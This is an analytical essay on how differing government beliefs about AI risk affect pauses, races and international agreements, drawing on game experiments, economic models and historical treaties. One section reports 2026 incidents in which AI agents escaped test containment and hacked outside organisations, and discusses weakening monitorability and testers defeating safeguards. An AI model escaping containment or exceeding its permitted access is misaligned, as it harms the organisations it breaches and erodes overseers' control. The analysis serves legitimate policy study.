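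The reason is that uncertainty reduces what a player gains by buying one more €1 chip. If the group has 149 chips and needs exactly 150, that chip saves the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the first hundred lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the €0.05 that every chip earns. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, but it returns less to the buyer than the €1 it costs. Each player therefore does better by leaving the purchase to others, so uncertainty turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

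More generally, if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of R chips, an extra chip is worth buying when 15/R + 0.05 is at least 1, or when R is at most about 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared ranges narrower and wider than that.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to be safe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
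|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of safety. Groups no longer had that success when the range was only ten chips wider.

The uncertainty about AI is far wider than 10%, but in theory a severe enough catastrophe could still make cooperation possible. The limit of 15.8 comes from a loss of €15 and rises in proportion to the loss. By the same formula, players who stood to lose €95 or more should be able to cooperate even when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Two governments that are equally unsure where the danger begins can therefore have different incentives to cooperate if one expects extinction and the other expects a serious accident.

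Safety tests might narrow the uncertainty as AI develops. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people in groups of six played a ten-round game much like the one from 2008. Most groups began knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range.

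To compare the groups, Hurlstone and colleagues counted how many had paid at least $120, the midpoint of every range. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold from the start did, compared with three of the ten that never received a warning. Among groups warned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, only four did, and among those warned that it was between $108 and $132, seven did. With so few groups, even the difference between three and seven could be due to chance. Only two of the groups with the more precise warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

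For AI, a test result that shows only that danger lies somewhere ahead may therefore change little. The players also had no reason to doubt the warning, whereas a government might suspect a rival of using alarming test results to slow it down. Experimenters usually tell players the odds, but no one can give governments reliable odds for AI. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when even the odds are unknown, while others find no significant difference.

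### When some players have less to fear

In the experiments described so far, every player in a group had the same information and faced the same loss. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) varied the risk between simulated agents that learn from the results of their past choices. In groups of six, each agent either gave up 10% of its money or gave nothing. If fewer than three contributed, each agent risked losing 70% of what it had left. Half the population faced a higher risk than average, and half faced a lower one.

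The agents at high risk contributed more than they would have at the average risk, but not enough to make up for the drop in contributions from the agents at low risk. Total contributions fell, and fewer groups reached the target. Similarly, in the calculations for two states, a government that already feared the danger could not restore a joint pause just by fearing it more.

Merhej and colleagues argue that agents behave the same way whether they really face different risks or only think they do. That is reasonable for a single decision, but their simulated agents learned from repeated losses. A government that underestimates the danger from AI may never get the chance to learn from a first catastrophe, so its mistaken belief could last much longer than it would in the simulation.

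Human players have also failed badly when the poorer members of a group face the greater risk, because the richer, safer members contribute proportionally less. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), players started with different amounts of money and faced a 50% chance of losing it all. Inequality made success less likely, but letting players announce what they intended to give made it much more likely. Hurlstone and colleagues explain that the rich players could signal that they would pay more than their share, and the poor players trusted them.

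Players in both of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments could also announce their plans, but when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, most broke their promises. Talks seem to help people who already have a reason to keep their word. A worried government could use talks to offer an unconvinced one compensation, but the offer would need to be worth accepting after the talks ended.

### Governments that agree for different reasons

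In the race models, disagreement prevented an agreement. However, Frankel and Rockett (1988) found in *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers Do Not Agree* that governments with different views of the economy can usually find a deal that both like, but that the deal can make them worse off.

Frankel and Rockett studied the United States and the other rich countries deciding how much to expand or contract their money supplies. Each side wanted its output and trade balance to be as close as possible to a target, and each side's policy affected the other's economy. Economists disagreed about those effects, sometimes even about whether an expansion abroad would help or hurt. Frankel and Rockett took ten leading economic models and tried all 1,000 combinations of one model for what the United States believed, one for what the other countries believed, and one for how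 the world really worked.

*Obstacles to International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination* (Frankel 1988) reports the results of a study that worked out, for each pair of beliefs two sides might hold, what they would do separately and what deal they would strike. The study then used the model chosen as reality to calculate the deal's actual effects.

| | Better off | Worse off | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
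| United States | 546 | 321 | 133 |
| Other rich countries | 539 | 327 | 134 |

Each side misjudged the deal because it relied on its own model. Suppose the United States believed the Federal Reserve's model and the other countries believed the model of the OECD, an organisation of rich countries. Each side would fear that expanding alone would hurt its trade balance, so they would agree to expand together. But if any of three other models was correct, the joint expansion would leave both worse off.

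Even these figures overstate how well coordination works, because they include cases in which a government happened to hold the correct model and so could not lose. An earlier version of the study, *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policy-Makers Disagree on the Model* (Frankel and Rockett, 1986), used eight models and also gave separate results for the 336 combinations in which both governments were wrong in different ways. The United States gained from coordination in 168 of these, or half, and lost in 156.

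These countries had different goals as well as different models. Frankel had already studied two authorities in the same country that wanted exactly the same results but believed different models. Their deals improved matters in 819 of 1,210 cases, or about 68%. He concluded that disagreement about how the economy works may be a more serious obstacle than the lack of institutions to enforce agreements. A common aim helped less than one would expect from the argument that rivals will cooperate because they all want to avoid a catastrophe.

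Nor is it enough for governments to share a belief. Frankel also let both sides give equal weight to all ten models. They then had the same view and only one deal to make, and it left the United States worse off under eight of the ten possible realities. (The deal still looked attractive beforehand, presumably because the expected gains under the other two were large.)

Something similar could happen with AI. Two governments might agree to confine advanced development to a few secret, heavily guarded laboratories, one because it fears theft and the other because it fears careless private companies. If preventing loss of control turned out to depend on outside scrutiny, the agreement would increase the danger while both governments believed they had reduced it. The percentages do not apply to AI, since they come from economic models of the 1980s and measure how often a country loses, not how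 much.

Frankel suggests that an important function of cooperation should be to develop and exchange information, because better knowledge can be worth a lot compared with coordination itself. Holtham and Hughes Hallett, in *International Policy Cooperation and Model Uncertainty*, propose that governments choose a model and a policy together, so that the gains are less vulnerable to a mistake. According to Frankel, they would also rule out any deal that one side expects to harm the other, because the injured side would probably abandon it once it noticed the harm. For AI, a joint study of the danger could therefore be valuable well before the two sides were ready for a treaty.

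*Analytic Uncertainty and International Cooperation* (Iida 1993) brought this problem into the study of international relations. It separates analytic uncertainty, not knowing how the world works, from strategic uncertainty, not knowing what the other side wants. Inspections and trust-building mostly address strategic uncertainty. A state can use them to confirm that a rival has paused, but not to learn whether the pause was necessary.

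### Deals that depend on what happens

Disagreement can also make a deal easier to reach. Lax and Sebenius (1986), in *The Manager as Negotiator*, argue that parties with different forecasts can write terms that depend on which forecast comes true, so that each side expects to benefit.

Suppose government A thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI system will fail an agreed safety test within two years, while government B puts the chance at 5%. They consider a promise that both will halt development if a system fails. A would gain 10 units from a halt, and B would lose 10. A therefore expects to gain 4 from the promise, while B expects to lose only 0.5, so B would make the promise in return for any concession worth more than 0.5, and A would offer up to 4. If both had put the chance at 20%, A would have expected to gain 2 and B to lose 2, so no concession would have left both better off.

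Many developing countries expected deep-sea mining to be extremely profitable and mining companies did not, so the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention set a payment that rose with the miners' returns. Governments dropped those terms in 1994, before any commercial mining had begun, so they were never tested in practice.

For AI, the event that triggers the terms has to come before the catastrophe, because terms triggered by human extinction could never be carried out. If the trigger is a failed safety test, both governments have to accept the result, and a developer could train its system to pass without making it any safer. The larger difficulty is that B agrees to stop because it doesn't expect a system to fail. If one does, B will have to stop just when AI has become powerful enough to be worth a great deal. The failure might persuade B that A was right, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

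Still, such a deal avoids the main difficulty in the race models, because B only has to agree on what evidence would change its mind, even if it doesn't share A's fears today. A government confident in its view should find that fairly easy.

### Not knowing who will lose

Young (1989), in *The Politics of International Regime Formation*, argues that states agree on rules more easily when they can't foresee how the rules will affect them, because each then has reason to want terms it could accept whatever position it ends up in. This is often called the veil of uncertainty. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which countries do better if they negotiate before, rather than after, they learn who will gain most from an agreement.

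The race models give this some support. In "Racing to the Precipice", disaster was least likely when no team knew any team's capabilities, including its own. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states pause more readily when technological uncertainty is high. Uncertainty about who will win makes fair terms more attractive. Threshold experiments don't contradict this, because they test uncertainty about where disaster begins, which weakens each player's reason to contribute to safety.

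Uncertainty also makes it easier for states to lie. *How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation* points out that ambitious agreements have to compensate the states they would weaken most. If nobody can tell which states those are, others will falsely claim to be vulnerable, either to receive compensation or to avoid paying it. A state asked to pause its AI programme could easily exaggerate how much the pause would weaken it.

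The veil of uncertainty about who will win or lose is also thinner for AI than for many environmental problems. The United States and China can already compare their models and chips, and a state that thinks it is winning will not bargain as if it might lose. Both governments may feel sure of winning even when the outcome is uncertain. The argument therefore supports holding talks early, before one side has a clear lead, but uncertainty alone gives little reason to expect them to succeed.

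### Ozone and nuclear weapons

Earlier agreements help show whether governments need to agree about a danger before they act on it. The usual example of success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Britain and France, which had large CFC producers, remained much more doubtful into the 1980s.

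British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers did not establish that CFCs were responsible until around the time governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and in the months after. Under the original protocol, governments aimed to halve CFC consumption. In 1990, with the science much firmer, they agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000. Governments therefore signed the protocol when they shared a suspicion of danger, and became convinced of it only later.

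Experts helped to create that suspicion. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, describes how networks of specialists, which he calls epistemic communities, explain complicated problems to governments and help them identify their own interests. The treaty also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that a country will want to join if it would lose more from those restrictions than it would gain by letting others do the work. A government could therefore sign without being especially worried about ultraviolet radiation.

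Trade restrictions might similarly draw smaller countries into an AI agreement, since many of them depend on imported chips and models. The restrictions would put much less pressure on the United States or China, which lead the industry. CFC producers could also sell substitutes, but a country that gives up superintelligence has no obvious replacement for the power it hoped to gain.

US–Soviet arms control began with even less agreement. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments set up a hotline, an early confidence-building measure that required only a shared fear of misunderstanding. Limits on weapons took longer. *The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the ideas behind them from a group of American scientists and strategists to the US government and then to the Soviet Union, partly through private meetings between experts.

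One of these ideas was that defences against missiles would encourage the other side to build more missiles, so both countries would be safer with fewer defences. When US officials argued this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he rejected it. Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

The two governments therefore shared some beliefs before they signed the treaty, but these were narrow. They still disagreed about much of nuclear strategy, and their leaders did not jointly declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" until 1985. It's also hard to tell how much the experts' ideas mattered, because the Soviet Union may have signed partly out of fear of losing a costly missile defence race to a richer rival with better technology.

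This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that governments can agree on one specific danger without sharing a whole theory of it. But both superpowers had tested hundreds of nuclear weapons and knew what they could do, whereas no government has seen an AI system escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Their satellites could also count missile launchers, which are much easier to see than software. And the 1972 treaty left both countries with enough missiles to destroy each other, so neither lost its ability to deter an attack. A government that expects superintelligence to settle its rivalry permanently would give up far more by pausing, and would probably need to be much surer of the danger than the governments that signed in 1972 or 1987.

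## When states disagree about whether AI can be controlled

Two governments can agree on how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe and still want opposite policies because they disagree about what would prevent it.

One government may see control as an engineering task. Aircraft became safer because engineers kept building, flying and fixing them, and on this view AI will too. Developers have to work with capable systems to learn how to control them, so a pause would also delay safety work. Another government may think control methods will stop working once a system is capable enough to get around them. Success in controlling today's systems would then be a poor guide to controlling later ones, and developers might not get a second chance after the first serious failure.

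Suppose two governments both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and each would accept a two-year pause in AI development if it cut that chance by at least three percentage points. One government trusts engineering and thinks a pause would only reduce the chance to 9%, so it continues development. The other thinks a pause would reduce it to 2%, so it wants to pause. Both could sincerely promise to keep AI "under human control", a phrase from the 2026 meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi.

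### Trusting one's own developers more than the rival's

A government that thinks nobody can control advanced AI has reason to want every state, including itself, to stop developing it. A government that trusts its own developers to control advanced AI, but not its rival's, may come to see racing to build it first as the safe choice.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if states A and B are equally capable and B is racing, A wins 50% of the time by racing too and 32% of the time by pausing. The model assumes that every racing project has the same 15% risk of catastrophe, but A may think its own project is safer than B's.

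| Risk A sees in its own project | Risk A sees in B's project | Chance of catastrophe if A races | Chance of catastrophe if A pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 25% | 15% | 17.0% |

In the second row, pausing looks more dangerous to A than racing because it lets B win more often. This happens whenever A thinks its own project is less than about 36% as dangerous as B's. A can reason this way without wanting to dominate the world, and B may believe the same about A. If both projects really carry a 15% risk, each government is adding to the danger by racing while believing it is reducing it.

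A's reasoning holds only if B is racing. If B paused and took every precaution, A could only add to the risk by racing. But A would have to trust B's precautions, which is difficult for a government that already considers B's developers careless.

Tan calls this "benevolent preemption". In the earlier example from his model, where the harm from a catastrophe is ten times the cost of building AGI, a state prefers to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 1.18 times that cost. If the state gives its own system an 85% chance of being safe but its rival's only 75%, the threshold falls to zero, so it would deploy even an almost worthless system to stop its rival from deploying one. Tan sees the same reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, although they also have commercial reasons to present their companies as the responsible ones.

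People can also behave recklessly without particularly liking risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent for at least five rounds, and each unsafe choice raised their risk of a setback. Their attitude to risk did not fully explain their choices, which also depended on what they had done early on, how the opponent behaved and how much they feared falling behind. The setback affected only the person who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't test a shared catastrophe. If anything, people should be more careful when they alone will suffer from a mistake.

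### When capability runs ahead of safety

The decision to slow down also depends on how quickly safety research progresses. Fudenberg and Koh include this in their model of two competing firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The capability frontier is the level reached by the more capable firm. A safety threshold represents what safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

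There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time. As the gap between the frontier and the threshold widens, the risk never falls and usually grows. "Pacing" means keeping the frontier level with the threshold, so firms that pace continue to develop at speed *g*.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest version of the model, the risk is the same, λ, at any point above the threshold. If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's slowdown makes up for part of its own. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − *g*)α. Comparing the risk with these two costs gives three regions:

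- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is stable.
- If λ is between the two costs, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The table uses illustrative values of 0.4 for α and 0.3 for β, with time in years.

| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Only racing | Either | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Risk below 8% a year | 8–32% | Above 32% |
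| 0.5 | Risk below 5% a year | 5–20% | Above 20% |
| 0.8 | Risk below 2% a year | 2–8% | Above 8% |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms lose less speed by waiting for it. At a *g* of 0.8, they lose only a fifth. But it also works against pacing by making racing less dangerous, since the frontier pulls ahead of the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong as the second, provided the risk doesn't rise more and more steeply as the gap widens. Even so, if the risk rises steadily from zero, racing can remain stable however close safety progress comes to full speed.

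If the frontier is already above the threshold, firms have to pause for safety to catch up, and existing capabilities remain dangerous during the pause. With a *g* of 0.5, a risk of 10% a year and profits discounted at 15% a year, two equally capable firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. Otherwise, they keep racing. Pessimism about safety research can therefore lead to racing, just as optimism can.

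Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, as they can when their internal models are more capable than their released ones. If a rival sees new capabilities only after a delay of L years, a firm can race in secret and build a lead of L(1 − *g*) before the rival responds. With the same values as before, pacing can continue with a delay of up to 3.3 years when the risk is 10% a year, but only up to about eight months when it is 6%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking progress inside companies.

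### If the two players disagree

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree about the risk, the threshold and how fast it is rising, and a disaster costs them only profits. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would be willing to pace at a lower risk than a firm would. The cases below extend the model to two governments with different beliefs.

Suppose both states think *g* is 0.5, but A puts the risk at 10% a year and B puts it at 3%. B's estimate is below the 5% cutoff, so B races no matter what A does. If the two are equally capable, A gains no safety by slowing down, because the risk depends on the more capable side and B will keep advancing. A therefore races too, and would even if it put the risk at 50% a year.

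If A had a lead equal to a year's progress at racing speed, it could spend two years developing at the pace safety allowed before B caught up. By A's own estimate, this would be worthwhile only if the risk was above 20% a year.

The governments could instead agree about the risk but disagree about how fast safety research is progressing. Suppose A thinks this rate, *g*, is 0.5, B thinks it is 0.8, and both want to develop AI no faster than *g*. B develops at a speed of 0.8 and believes it is being careful. A thinks AI is getting further ahead of safety research every year and concludes that B is cheating. Inspectors could confirm B's speed exactly, but this would not settle the dispute because the governments disagree about *g*.

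Confidence in safety research can also make a government more willing to cooperate, as long as it accepts that development should wait for that research. If both governments put the risk at 3% a year, B, the more confident one, would agree to pace because it expects to give up little, while A would prefer to race.

A more awkward disagreement is about where the threshold is now. Suppose A thinks the frontier has already passed it, while B thinks the frontier would need another year of racing to reach the threshold's current level. With a *g* of 0.5, B would race for two years before slowing down, because the threshold would rise half as fast as the frontier. Both governments follow the rule that capability should never exceed safety, but A wants to stop immediately and B sees no reason to slow down yet. B can sincerely promise to slow down later, though A will probably hear this as an excuse.

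Disagreement about risk is more harmful when states can hide their AI capabilities. A government that sees a risk of 10% a year could keep to an agreement even if inspectors took three years to detect a secret race, but one that sees a risk of 6% would be tempted to cheat if detection took more than eight months. Inspections therefore have to be fast enough to deter the less worried government.

### How governments interpreted the 2026 test incidents

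In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped containment during testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, 2026). About a week later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported a similar incident in August. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's response.

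A government that sees control as an engineering problem could reasonably conclude that testers had given powerful systems too much access and needed to fix their procedures. A government with more doubts about control could just as reasonably worry that AI agents were already exceeding their instructions while developers intended to build far more capable ones.

American politicians disagreed about the response. White House officials said they were following events, and Trump spoke of possible controls on AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*. His administration had already planned security tests for models with advanced hacking abilities, but these were voluntary. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Democratic senator Ron Wyden thought the response was inadequate.

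House Democrats told Anthropic that the incidents could seriously affect national security, and called for hearings. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests* reports that Trump complained Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". Members of Congress also proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities force models to shut down, according to TechNews' *OpenAI 代理失控釀網攻，白宮提「AI 強制關閉」法案* (2026). Even this proposal assumes that people can keep control, since a shutdown order works only if officials notice the problem in time and the system can't avoid being switched off.

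Chinese state media focused on how Hugging Face had dealt with the attack. The company had used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to analyse the data after leading US models refused because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cited experts who argued that openness and cooperation would deal with global AI risks better than barriers to technology. *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (People's Daily Online, 2026) compared the incident to the film *The Terminator* and credited Chinese AI with helping to resolve it.

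These articles come from state media, so they are only indirect evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. They acknowledge that AI can get out of control, but in their accounts the developers who lose control are American. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, describes fears among some people in the United States that safety restrictions on US models would drive customers to Chinese ones.

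An accident in a rival's laboratory can strengthen the case for racing. Suppose China puts the risk of its own project at 10% and that of the American project at 15%. By the earlier calculation, it sees a 12.5% chance of catastrophe if it joins a race and 10.2% if it pauses. If an American accident leads China to raise its estimate for the American project to 30% while keeping its own at 10%, the chance of catastrophe becomes 20% if it races and 20.4% if it pauses. China now sees more danger in both options, but considers racing slightly safer than pausing.

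In response, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By October, it was ready to resume most of the paused tests. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's finding that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The paper also states that alignment is not solved.

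This finding matters more for the dispute about control than another escaped agent would. Better containment can deal with a faulty test environment, but weaker monitoring suggests that oversight itself may get harder as AI improves. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) makes a similar point about the AI companies, which quickly tightened containment after the incidents while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind. Someone who trusts engineering could answer that AISI caught the problem early, so researchers still have time to work on it.

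An earlier British announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, could also support either view. The time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Yet testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

### Whether more evidence would settle the disagreement

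In principle, more incidents should bring governments' beliefs together. Suppose government A thinks there is a 50% chance that control will fail at high capability, and government B thinks there is a 5% chance. Both think an incident like those of 2026 is twice as likely if control will eventually fail than if it will not. After one incident, A's estimate rises to 67% and B's to 9.5%, which widens the gap from 45 percentage points to about 57. B does not consider failure more likely than not until the fifth independent incident, when its estimate reaches 63% and A's reaches 97%. Waiting for incidents to persuade B would therefore mean going through several serious ones.

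States A and B may never come to agree if they disagree about what an incident means. If B thinks accidents in testing are equally likely whether or not control will eventually fail, accidents will not change its view. If B is impressed by how quickly engineers fixed the problem, it may even become more confident that AI can be controlled, while A becomes more alarmed.

Tan is more pessimistic and argues that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of ending civilisation, will not deter a race because the winner still takes everything. In his own model, though, they have some effect. If an accident lowers both states' confidence in safety from 85% to 50%, AGI has to be worth 2 rather than 1.18 before a state prefers to deploy first. But deploying is worth the risk in itself only if AGI is worth at least 12, so even after an accident that frightened both sides equally, there would still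 be a wide range of values at which states would race to deploy AGI despite the risk outweighing the benefit.

Weaker monitoring would also make it harder to learn from the absence of incidents. Suppose A puts the chance of a failure of control at 50%. If monitors would catch such a failure within a year 90% of the time, a year without incidents would lower A's estimate to 9%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, the estimate would fall to 41%. B might take the same year without incidents as proof that its engineers had succeeded in controlling AI.

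Governments would therefore have to share enough detail about accidents to tell whether an AI agent escaped because of a careless setup or because it defeated sound precautions. Published summaries may not show this. Governments would also need to run the same tests on their own models, because they can easily blame an accident abroad on foreign carelessness. Most importantly, they would have to agree beforehand on which results would count as evidence that control was failing. They could also compare estimates of how quickly safety research is progressing. Otherwise, a government that wants to pace AI development could think a rival is cheating when the rival is only more optimistic about that research.

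Some sharing already happens, mostly between allies. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and in June it published a joint statement with Germany on AI safety. It has also released some of its testing tools publicly, so in principle China could use them too.

The United States has become less open. Its government centre for testing AI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's staff now answer informally to a White House office. This could also make the centre's results less credible abroad.

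Rivals also have good reasons to keep incident details secret, since a full account can reveal what a model can do and how to attack the systems around it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy and that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Sharing test methods and agreed pass marks would give away less than sharing models or full incident records. Both states would then agree on what a failed test means, though each would still have to trust the other's results or let inspectors check them.

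## When states disagree about what counts as a takeover

Two governments could agree on the result of every safety test and still disagree about what they were trying to prevent. A promise to keep AI under human control rules out control by machines but doesn't specify which humans will be in control, and some governments may worry more about that.

### Five outcomes with one name

"Takeover" can refer to at least five outcomes:

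- AI systems seize power, and people can't take it back.
- A rival state uses AI that obeys it to gain permanent dominance.
- A few companies control the most advanced systems and, through them, much of the economy.
- A ruling party or elected government loses its hold at home.
- People hand decisions to machines one at a time until they can no longer reverse the process.

A measure that guards against one of these outcomes can bring another closer, or look to a rival as if it will.

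| Measure | What it guards against | What it can bring closer |
|---|---|---|
| Confining advanced AI to a few guarded laboratories | AI systems escaping control | Control by a few companies or states |
| Releasing models for anyone to download | Control by a few companies | Dangerous systems that nobody can recall |
| Denying a rival advanced chips | The rival's dominance | One's own dominance, as the rival sees it |
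| Using AI to police dissent | A ruling party's loss of power | Gradual transfer of decisions to machines |
| Making AI reliably obedient | AI systems seizing power | Dominance by whoever owns them |

China already uses AI in policing. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Mei (2026) describes how the Communist Party increasingly relies on AI to manage threats to its rule, and warns that this might create new vulnerabilities. Military rivalry can also push governments to hand decisions to machines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A government could therefore give up human control of its weapons to prevent a takeover by a rival.

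### How much it matters who wins

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a safe defeat scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The earlier examples set W to 1. A state that expects to lose only some trade and prestige if a rival wins might have a W of 0.3. A ruling party that expects a victorious rival to overthrow it might have a W of 2, so a safe defeat would score −1. The published model only covers values of W up to 1, so the results below extend it.

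For two equally capable states with the same settings as before, a state joins a pause if

*q*(1 + C) ≥ 0.264W,

where *q* is the risk it sees in racing and C is the cost of a catastrophe. It pauses even against a racing rival if *q*(1 + C) ≥ 0.559W(1 − *q*).

| W | C needed to join a pause at 15% risk | C needed to join a pause at 5% risk | C needed to pause regardless at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
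| 0.3 | Any | 0.58 | Any |
| 1 | 0.76 | 4.28 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 9.55 | 5.33 |

A state that sees a 15% risk will pause whether or not its rival does if losing is only mildly bad. If losing is itself a disaster, the state will join a pause only if C exceeds about 2.5.

Suppose A and B both put the risk at 15% and both have a C of 1.5, but A has a W of 0.3 and B has a W of 2. A pauses and B races, even though they agree completely about loss of control. A will probably conclude that B is reckless about AI, but B is racing because it is afraid of A.

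More alarming evidence about AI could change B's mind, but only if it raised B's estimate of the risk from 15% to about 21%. Reassurance about A's intentions would work just as well if it lowered B's W from 2 to about 1.4. The shared-interest argument is mainly about the danger from AI, so it tends to leave out reassurance.

Progress in safety research can also end a pause, because a lower risk makes racing more attractive. Two states with a W of 1 and a C of 1.5 will pause together at a 15% risk. If researchers cut the risk to 10%, *q*(1 + C) falls from 0.375 to 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.264. Both states then race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 10%. With a W of 0.3, the pause would last until the risk fell to about 3%. Sharing safety research is still worthwhile if the states would race anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points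 out that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### What Washington and Beijing fear

American leaders often talk as if W were very high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Chan, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, calls the race a contest between nations "over global power and influence".

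The US government's actions are less consistent. It has repeatedly loosened chip export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a Chinese victory would be a disaster would be unlikely to sell China chips that could help it win. Either W is lower than the speeches imply, or commercial interests sometimes outweigh fear.

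In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six major risks, starting with threats to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He worried about "hostile forces" using AI to spread political rumours and stir up confrontation. He also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, describes the ministry's concern that cheap, persuasive machine-written text could threaten the party's "leadership and governing position".

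Chen also feared foreign control of the technology. *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports his warning that leading AI countries could cite national security to restrict technology, monopolise standards and build closed systems. A security minister's job is to protect the party, so Chen's priorities may not be those of the whole government. Still, Chen's article shows how an American lead could frighten Beijing even if no war followed.

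The party is wary of Chinese AI too. In *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, Woo (2025) reports that Beijing requires companies to filter politically sensitive material out of training data and to give chatbots an ideological test before release. The party considers a chatbot that criticises it already slightly out of control, while an American developer might consider the same chatbot safe.

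The party's fear of American AI raises W, which encourages racing, while its fear of Chinese AI makes victory less attractive. If winning would weaken the party at home enough to halve the value of victory, the C it needs to join a pause at a 15% risk falls from 0.76 to 0.38 when W is 1. Anxiety about party rule could therefore make China more or less cautious, depending on whose AI the party thinks is the greater threat.

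### A DeepSeek researcher on American companies

Some people in China are more afraid of American companies than of the American government. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, discusses a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published on 13 September 2026. Liu wrote that AI could lead either to communism, with much higher living standards for all, or to the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI.

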